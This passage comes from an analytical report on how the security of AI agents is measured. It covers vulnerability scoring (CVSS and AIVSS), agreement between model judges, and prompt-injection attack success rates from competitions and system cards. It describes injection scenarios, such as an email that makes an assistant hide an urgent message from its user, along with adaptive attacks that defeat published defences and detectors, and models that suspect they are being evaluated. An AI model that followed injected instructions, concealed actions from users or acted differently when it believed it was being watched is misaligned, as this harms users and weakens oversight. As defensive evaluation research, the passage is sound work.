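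Analysts could agree on bands more often in version 0.8 because the formula rates every flaw with a published exploit and no mitigation as Critical once an agent's factor sum reaches 9.5. Two analysts could then disagree completely about the flaw and still report the same band.

### How people score ordinary software flaws

Studies of CVSS show much weaker agreement. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each person scored four flaws with version 3.1. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users said cause arguments, and took the correct answers from CVSS's documentation.

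| Flaw | Metric | Correct answer | Share who chose it | Agreement (Finn's coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web content opened in Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF opened in Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% | 0.21 |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% | 0.75 |
| Malicious link that runs code on a web page | User Interaction | Required | 76% | 0.25 |
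| Malicious code stored on a web page | User Interaction | Required | 58% | 0.02 |

Finn's coefficient is near 0 when ratings are no more consistent than random ones and 1 when everyone agrees. The 0.75 for intercepted traffic overstates agreement. About 30% of people chose Adjacent, which means the attacker must be on a nearby network, and the coefficient counts this as a small disagreement because Adjacent is next to Network on the scale. The ratings were about as divided as those for the two malicious files.

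Many of these disputes are about what a metric means. For example, code stored on a web page runs when somebody visits the page, and people disagreed about whether a visit counts as user interaction, although the documentation counts it. Prompt injection raises similar questions. OWASP, for instance, rated an attacker's own conversation as user interaction.

The worst results came from a metric called Scope, which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Around 60% of people answered Unchanged and 40% Changed for each of the five flaws examined, although the correct answer was Changed for two and Unchanged for three. The flaw itself seems to have had little influence on the answer. CVSS version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, replaced Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems. Analysts still have to decide where one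 system ends and the next begins, which is hard for an agent connected to many tools.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) landed in a different band. Of these, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Participants matched their own earlier band 57% of the time, which is less often than different raters matched each other in Aviv and colleagues' study (92.5%).

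Part of that gap comes from the choice of flaws. Wunder and colleagues looked for difficult cases, and two of the four flaws in the follow-up were ones that people in the main survey had scored less consistently than a similar flaw. The other two were weaknesses that can help an attacker but do no damage alone, such as a web server revealing its version number. CVSS has no clear guidance on scoring these, and one participant described choosing Physical as the attack vector just to force the score down to Low. Missing safeguards in a language model deployment, such as an email filter, could be hard to score for the same reason.

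Experience did not improve accuracy. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it, and the median assessment took five minutes. A company that wants consistent AIVSS scores would probably gain more from written rulings on disputed cases than from hiring senior analysts. Aviv and colleagues gave their raters such rules, including one that non-determinism counts only when a decision by the model helps the attack succeed.

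### Agreement between model judges

Some researchers replace human analysts with language models, which can score thousands of cases cheaply. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) used misleading text and altered images to attack models that interpret chest X-rays, then had GPT-4o-mini and Claude rate each response from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability, for a total between 0 and 32.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report contradictory figures for agreement between model judges. Their methods section gives average correlations between the judges above 0.82 on all eight dimensions, but their results section gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.76. The results section also gives average differences between the judges of 3.06 to 6.32 rating points, although two ratings on a 0-to-4 scale cannot differ by more than 4. The paper does not reconcile these numbers, so it is weak evidence that model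 judges agree.

If the lower correlations are right, they undermine the paper's largest finding. The attacks raised scores most for persistence, which is whether an attack continues to affect later answers. The judges also agreed least on persistence, with a correlation of 0.22, so one judge's ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in the other's.

Two judges can disagree about severity even if their ratings correlate perfectly. If one judge always scores each of the eight dimensions one point higher than the other does, the correlation is 1, but their totals differ by 8. A response that gets a total of 4 from one judge, which is Low risk, would get 12 from the other, which is High.

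Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the end of a feeding tube is in the lower oesophagus, but the attacked model places it in the right side of the chest. A clinician who relied on that answer could endanger the patient. A judge with little radiology knowledge, or without access to the X-ray, might rate the answer as harmless. A second judge with the same limits would probably do the same, and their agreement would look like evidence of accuracy. Comparing the judges' ratings with those of radiologists would test validity. Sadanandan and Behzadan made manual spot checks and recommend human review of subtle cases, but they report no such comparison.

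Most raters can agree on a wrong answer, so measuring agreement alone does not show whether they are correct. Wunder and colleagues asked participants what the CVSS availability metric covers. The documentation limits it to the performance and operation of the affected component, and 38% chose that answer, while 57% also included the availability of data.

### Whether scores tell attacks apart

If a system gives every attack the same score, its scores are perfectly reliable but don't help anyone decide what to fix. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined this problem in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, before AIVSS existed. They collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model theft and training data poisoning. They scored each attack with four systems: CVSS, the decision-tree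 method SSVC, OWASP's older Risk Rating, and DREAD, a checklist that rates qualities such as damage and ease of exploitation.

Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, did the initial scoring. The researchers averaged the models' answers, rounded them to the nearest whole unit and reviewed the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with named categories they used entropy:

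Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks in each category. If all eight prompt injections are rated Network for attack vector, the entropy is 0 bits, so the metric cannot distinguish them. If four are rated Network and four Local, the entropy is 1 bit.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that scores varied little across attacks overall. Factors with a fixed set of values, such as those in CVSS, did little to distinguish the attacks, while more general factors did better. They concluded that existing scoring systems do not suit attacks on language models and that the field needs new metrics.

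The models may have caused some of this uniformity. They may default to a typical rating for unfamiliar attacks, and averaging removes further differences. Ratings of 6, 7 and 9 for one attack and 8, 7 and 7 for another both become 7. The researchers tested their method on nine older software flaws with published ratings. The models' combined CVSS ratings varied from flaw to flaw and exactly matched the published ones for seven of the nine. But the flaws date from 2014 to 2019, and the published CVSS ratings may have been in the models' training data. The SSVC ratings matched completely for only one flaw. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw.

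Low variation can also be correct. Attackers reach most hosted models over a network, so rating the attack vector as Network for nearly every attack is accurate, though it doesn't help distinguish between them. The coefficient of variation also depends on where a scale starts. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 have a coefficient of 0.41, while ratings of 6, 7 and 8 have the same gaps but a coefficient of 0.12. Human experts would need to score the same 56 attacks to show how much of the uniformity came from the scoring systems.

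The project's own contributors scored OWASP's ten worked examples for AIVSS, which avoids the problem of model raters. The examples' CVSS bands have an entropy of 1.90 bits out of a possible 2, but their AIVSS version 0.8 bands have only 0.88 bits. The attacks and their CVSS ratings are the same in both cases, so the drop in entropy comes from the AIVSS adjustment, which gives highly capable agents similar scores.

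### What OWASP's contributors ranked highest

A survey of experts provides a rough check on the convergent validity of AIVSS. In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the AIVSS project to rank its ten categories of agent risk. They put access control violation first, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and by goal manipulation. Orchestration exploitation, tool misuse and memory manipulation came next, then supply-chain risk and identity impersonation. Untraceability and cascading failures came last.

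The worked examples rank the categories differently from the survey. Goal manipulation, one of the contributors' top three, has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten, at 7.1. Cascading failures, near the bottom of the survey, score 9.4. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If categories that OWASP groups together are treated as tied, the correlation between the survey and the scores is about 0.03. Without goal manipulation it rises to about 0.3, which is still weak. With so few categories, though, one unusual example can change the result a lot.

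This is poor evidence of convergent validity, but it doesn't show that AIVSS's score for goal manipulation is wrong. The contributors ranked whole categories, whereas each AIVSS score applies to one scenario. In OWASP's scenario for goal manipulation, an online assistant gives inaccurate answers. OWASP attributes the contributors' high ranking to the irreversible harm a manipulated agent could do to production infrastructure, financial systems or safety controls. A scenario where an attacker redirects a payment agent would score much higher. Correcting the User Interaction rating in the existing scenario raises its score only to 8.6, which would rank it ninth of the ten.

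A fairer test would use several scenarios for each category, written by people who don't know the formula and ranked directly by experts from outside the project. The respondents to OWASP's survey were its own contributors, although OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal".

OWASP describes its list of core risks as running in descending order of expert-assessed severity, from tool misuse to goal manipulation. That order conflicts with the survey but matches the published scores from AIVSS version 0.5, apart from two swaps of neighbouring categories. The order may come from those scores, in which case it provides no independent support for them.

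In the OWASP survey, the average ranks of the ten categories covered only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for treating agent risks as interdependent and scoring them with many factors, but average ranks can also be close because contributors disagree. If half of them ranked tool misuse first and untraceability last, and the other half did the opposite, the two categories would have the same average rank. The spread of individual answers within each category would help distinguish these explanations.

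### Whether scores predict exploitation

CVSS is intended to measure only severity, but organisations also use it to decide what to fix first. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 59% of participants used CVSS for prioritisation and 56% used it in risk assessment. OWASP tells organisations to treat the AIVSS ranking as the primary input when they decide what to fix. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether high-scoring flaws are the ones that attackers use.

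Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, tested this for CVSS by comparing the scores of software flaws that attackers had exploited with those of similar flaws that they had not. Doctors used the same method in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing the smoking histories of people with the disease and similar people without it. Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. A published proof-of-concept exploit was a significantly better guide, and fixing flaws whose exploits were for sale in criminal markets reduced risk the most.

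An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), gives counts that make the result easier to interpret. It treats a flaw as exploited if the security company Symantec had recorded real attacks using it.

| Source of the flaws | Number of flaws | Exploited overall | Exploited, Medium or High CVSS | Exploited, Low CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal exploit kits | 103 | 76% | 82% | 20% |
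| Public database of exploits | 1,113 | 9.6% | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| National Vulnerability Database | 1,249 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

In the National Vulnerability Database sample, attackers exploited flaws with a Medium or High score about 3.6 times as often as flaws with a Low score. CVSS scores therefore carried some information about exploitation, but they were of little practical help because 77% of the flaws were Medium or High. A company that fixed all of those would have fixed 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, along with 912 that had no recorded exploitation. Of the flaws it fixed, 5.0% would have been exploited ones, compared with 4.2% if it had picked flaws at random.

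The sampling may have understated the link between CVSS scores and exploitation. The researchers selected flaws from the two larger databases so that the components of their CVSS scores resembled those of the exploited flaws, which allows a fair comparison of other risk factors but can hide differences in CVSS itself. The counts also combine Medium with High scores, so they provide little evidence on whether the highest scores deserve priority. Some flaws with no recorded attacks may also have been attacked.

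AIVSS applies a threat multiplier of 0.97 to flaws with a published exploit, which treats them as almost equal to flaws under real attack. Allodi and Massacci's findings support giving published exploits some weight, but not this much, since Symantec had recorded attacks on only about a tenth of the flaws in the public exploit database. OWASP may be right that attacks on agents are easier to reuse, and AI has also made ordinary exploits easier to write since 2013, but nobody has published the share of agent flaws with public exploits that have been attacked.

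For ordinary software, FIRST now also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a publicly catalogued flaw within the next 30 days. Its statistical model is built from records of past exploitation, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. Analysts can check these estimates against later attacks. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 5% each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them within 30 days, and a count of 5 or 300 would show that the model is faulty. A CVSS score of 7.5 can't be checked this way because it doesn't imply any particular number of attacks. However, EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do, which an organisation also needs to know.

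EPSS would not cover the retailer's refund flaw. It scores entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which would not normally include a risky combination of instructions, inbox access and refund authority inside one company. Even if the underlying model had an entry, EPSS would forecast attacks on that model in general, not on the retailer's assistant.

No published study appears to test AIVSS, or any other severity score designed for AI systems, against later exploitation or losses. Aviv and colleagues come closest, having built working attacks that covered all eight of their High threats, which shows that those attacks are feasible. They did not do the same for a comparison group of Medium and Low threats, so the demonstrations cannot show that higher scores correspond to easier or more damaging attacks. They also used their own test system, which has no history of real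 attacks, because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed.

A proper test would need analysts to score flaws in many live deployments before anyone knew which flaws attackers would use. Researchers would then record attacks and losses over a fixed period, and compare attacked flaws with similar flaws in deployments that attackers left alone. Because AIVSS is a severity score, they would also need to check whether higher-scoring flaws caused larger losses when exploited. Companies hold most of these records privately, and many may not notice a successful injection. The retailer, for example, would have to distinguish refunds caused by an attacker from the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

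## Attack success rates

An attack success rate is the percentage of attacks on a system that work. Testers measure it by attacking the system many times, whereas an analyst can assign a severity score without attacking anything. The same test results can yield several very different success rates.

### What the percentage counts

Five choices define an attack success rate. Testers choose a set of goals, the bad outcomes an attacker might want. They choose a set of attacks, or a person or program to invent them, and how many attempts to allow at each goal. They also choose a judge (a person, a program or a model) to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a rule for combining the verdicts into one number.

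Suppose the retailer tests its assistant against four goals, with five attempts at each.

| Goal | Successes in five attempts | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a false refund | 1 | Failed |
| Reveal another customer's address | 0 | Failed |
| Reveal the assistant's hidden instructions | 4 | Succeeded |
| Send a customer the wrong returns deadline | 1 | Failed |

The retailer could truthfully report any of several attack success rates from the 20 attempts. Six attempts worked, a rate of 30%. The attacker reached three of the four goals at least once, a rate of 75%. Counting only the first attempt at each goal gives 25%. If the retailer decides that revealing the instructions does no harm and drops that goal, the rate per attempt falls to 13% and the rate per goal to 67%.

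Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, jailbreak studies generally report attack success rate as a share of goals rather than of attacks. Prompt injection tests often count attempts, so readers have to check what each rate measures.

Judges also differ over what counts as success. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information already publicly available, according to SecurityWeek. A judge that counts any answer to a forbidden question as a success might have recorded successes where Anthropic found none.

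### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This calculation assumes that all goals are equally vulnerable. If instead attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal achieves only 1% of the goals.

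Most systems fall between these extremes. If goal i has its own probability pᵢ of being reached on each attempt, the share of goals reached after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all the goals. For a given average probability, this share is highest when all goals are equally vulnerable and lowest when each goal is either always or never reached. With a rate of 1% per attempt, the rate after 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere between 1% and 63%. Blocking senders after a few suspicious emails helps the retailer a lot if every goal is slightly vulnerable, but hardly at all if attacks on one goal always succeed.

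Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and all goals equally vulnerable, the one-attempt rate would imply 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. That extrapolation would have greatly overstated a persistent attacker's success, while the 4.7% figure alone would have greatly understated it. Reporting the rate at several attempt counts avoids both errors.

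### A public competition on indirect prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition. Gray Swan ran it with several model developers and UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

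The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, but the website hid the models' names.

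Most scenarios had two judges. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, meaning the reply gave the user no sign of the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

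Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These figures depend heavily on the denominator. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts.

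The gap between the most and least robust models also depends on the measure:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met every criterion | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, concealed or not | about 16% | about 2% | about 8 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 | 2.8 |
| Success of a fixed set of attacks from the competition | 45% | 2.5% | 18 |

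The organisers left four trial scenarios out of these results, and the 2% for Opus is an estimate based on its other published rates. A retailer loses the money from a false refund whether or not the assistant's reply conceals it, so the second row is more relevant to a retailer than the first. The third row exaggerates Gemini's weakness a little, because participants attacked Gemini about 19,600 times and Opus about 12,000 times.

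The 0.5% success rate for Opus is an average over attempts by experts and beginners. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert's chance of success was probably higher. The Decoder reported a Gray Swan benchmark that used strong attacks, in which a single attempt on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time.

A test that gives attackers generous access can still understate the danger if the attackers aren't strong enough. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. That is reasonable for attackers with the participants' skills, but a stronger attacker did much better. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a copy of the competition against GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. GPT-Red succeeded in 84%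 of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

### Rates in developers' system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers prompt injection. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with other developers' models on a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the size of that benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the figures OpenAI published in August for its GPT-5.6 models. The coding result for the older Claude Opus 4.8 comes from VentureBeat.

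| Model | Test | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | Same | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-Red | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct injection tests | GPT-Red | Average over attempts | about 0.05% |
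| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |

GPT-5.6 Sol has prompt injection success rates of 20%, 3.77% and 0.05%. The 0.05% doesn't apply to the retailer, because it covers only direct injection and the refund attack is indirect. Claude Opus 4.8's rates also differ between tests, at 7.03% in the coding test and 0.5% for one attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark.

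Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These safeguards scan incoming text for injections and check risky actions before the agent takes them. A company that uses the same model in its own software without them should not expect the same result. The 3.7% may be a share of attempts rather than scenarios, since no whole number of scenarios out of 129 comes to 3.7%, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a small true success rate.

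Attack success rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

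### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attack success rate is an estimate. The claim that system A is safer than system B covers attacks outside the test, just as a drug trial supports a claim about future patients.
2. The quantity being estimated depends on the rule for combining results and on the threat model, which must also define success.
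3. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable. No doctor would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.
4. Each rate must also measure its own quantity well. The test prompts must represent the goals, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success.
5. Many published comparisons fail to meet these conditions.

Their main example is a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 responses and counted a success if the most promising one passed the judge. The established method generated only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the difference in counting could account for much of the gap.

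Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. They sent it 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of that method's apparent effectiveness came from repeated attempts.

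The last premise is supported by a few well-known jailbreak studies, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The third premise is slightly too strict, because unequal tests can support a ranking if the inequality favours the system that did worse. Suppose attackers use the same goals and attacks on two systems, and reach 2% of goals on system A with 15 attempts per goal and 5% on system B with one attempt per goal. Although the combining rules differ, A is the more robust system in this test, because extra attempts can only raise the share of goals reached.

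Most of the objections disappear when every system is tested with the same goals, attacks, attempt counts and judges, as the Gray Swan benchmark does for models from several developers. A tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attacks is informative, even if neither percentage applies to the retailer's inbox. Judges can still err more often on one system's answers than on another's, but the difference in error rates would have to be very large to explain a tenfold gap.

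The ranking may not carry over to a different test, however. Opus 5 did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 2.0% against 5.9% after 15 attempts. In the browser test without safeguards Sonnet 5 did better, with 0.93% against 3.7%. OpenAI's models also changed places. Sol was the most robust GPT-5.6 model in Anthropic's comparison but the least robust in OpenAI's indirect tests, where its siblings Terra and Luna had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. (OpenAI's figures come from an August update, so the model versions may differ.)

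Attack success rates also depend on which models the attacks were first used against. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, did better on this fixed set than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A benchmark built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore show little difference in security among strong models.

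These reversals suggest that the tests have weak convergent validity when models have similar attack success rates. Claude models were the most robust group both in the competition and on the fixed set of attacks, so large differences seem more consistent across tests.

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of language model benchmarks published up to 2024, found that 78% of them defined what they were measuring, but that nearly half of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, were contested. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling (using whatever test items were easy to obtain). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often attack tests have these faults. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately when two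 of them assessed the same article, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Using the same test for everyone usually means using a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers aren't limited to a list. Suppose the retailer tries 100 known attacks on the refund tool. Ninety-nine always fail, and one works 90% of the time. The measured success rate is 0.9%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed 90% of the time. Adaptive attackers look for that attack by changing what they try in response to the defence. Because the average success rate on a list can't exceed the rate of the best attack, the error is always an underestimate.

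The success rate on a fixed list of attacks becomes a less reliable measure of security as the list ages. Developers read published attacks and train their defences on them, so success rates fall even if the defences have learned only to recognise those attacks. Gray Swan gave each developer in its competition the attacks on that developer's models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but any later benchmark that reused those attacks would overstate the improvement in security.

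In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. For two defences that change how the model's input presents untrusted text, success rates were as low as 1% with the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, and above 95% with adaptive attacks. For a defence that trains the model on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.

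Separate programs that detect attacks did little better. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the best let through 71%. More than 500 people took part in a contest to attack the defences. The participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in one subset, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

These percentages are not forecasts. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, gave it large computing resources and in some cases gave it access to the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing the retailer would not have. Secrecy offered only partial protection, though. One defence depends on attackers not knowing how it works, but attackers with no knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those with full knowledge.

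The models behind these defences are also old. An adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7% of single attempts on coding tasks, although the rate would naturally be higher after a long search. Fixed tests can still greatly understate the risk. Attacks may succeed only 2% of the time against a defence in a fixed test, yet that defence can offer almost no protection against a determined attacker.

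Nasr and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt to break a defence does not prove it secure, which is close to Herley's point about security in general. The strength of a low attack success rate as evidence of security therefore depends largely on how hard the testers tried to raise it. The detectors may still be useful to the retailer because they stop some careless or opportunistic attacks.

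### Refusals and other costs

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation also needs to measure how much legitimate work the defence blocks.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 show the trade-off. When they detect a request in certain risky fields, such as cybersecurity, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged at the launch in June that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered them, though Fable soon began answering it normally.

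By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the removed blocks had prevented little harm. But a count of blocks includes both harmless and dangerous requests, so it can't show how often the model wrongly refuses.

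Security and usefulness can improve together, but they don't always. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. However, the system card for the later GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), mentions regressions in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

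Prompt injection poses a particular problem for the retailer because customers' emails are supposed to contain requests. "Please refund the coat I returned" is an instruction from a stranger, and an assistant that ignores all such instructions is safe from injection but useless for customer service.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can stop far more genuine emails than attacks. Suppose ten of 100,000 emails contain an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks while wrongly stopping 1% of genuine emails. It will stop about ten attacks and about 1,000 genuine emails from customers.

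### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can also report how much effort an attack takes, in attempts, hours, money or skill. In the competition, participants needed about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5% did. If the retailer caps refunds at $50 and suspends an account after ten suspicious emails, a thief has little reason to try an attack that takes 200 attempts.

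Nasr and colleagues, who test whether a defence works at all, take a stricter view. They argue that a defence is not secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. This is the right standard for a system that guards state secrets. A retailer can accept a defence that fails it when a thief could steal only $50, because renting the cluster for a day would cost more than that.

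The more important objection for the retailer is that attacks can take far less effort once somebody finds a good one. Dziemian and colleagues identified a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The pattern may have been hard to find, but reusing it took only small changes. An average over all attempts mixes the effort needed to discover an attack with the much smaller effort needed to copy it. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red reduce the human labour further, so an effort estimate can go out of date even if the defence hasn't changed.

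Money is also an awkward unit. The competition's prize pool comes to less than $5 per successful attack, but this leaves out the participants' time, and many of them presumably won nothing. A more useful report would describe the attacker's skill and access, and list the number of attempts before the first success for each goal. If the attacker never achieved a goal, the report would give the limit on attempts, such as "more than 200".

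### Test rates and real incidents

No public study appears to have compared attack success rates with later incidents across a set of deployments, so it is unknown whether the rates predict incidents. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in production. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

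Part of the difficulty is that a success rate is only one of the inputs:

Expected successful attacks = number of attack attempts × success rate per attempt

If 20 of the retailer's next 100,000 emails contain an injection and 0.5% of injections work, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If a criminal group automates the attack and sends 20,000 injections, the expected number is 100, even though the success rate is still 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low rates are a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of external inputs a day, but this is true only if enough of those inputs are attacks, which no test of a model can measure.

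The success rate in the formula must also be the rate for real attackers, who may be less skilled than competition participants or may have a tool as strong as GPT-Red. The models may also behave differently outside tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

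Some evidence comes from conditions closer to real use. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a working AI-powered vending machine in its own office, with only partial knowledge of the system. After the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer checking its own product can report only the misuse it detects.

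The retailer is better placed to connect the two kinds of data. It could log every suspected injection, check refunds against warehouse records of returned goods, and calculate a success rate from real attacks.

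## Statistical bounds on failure rates

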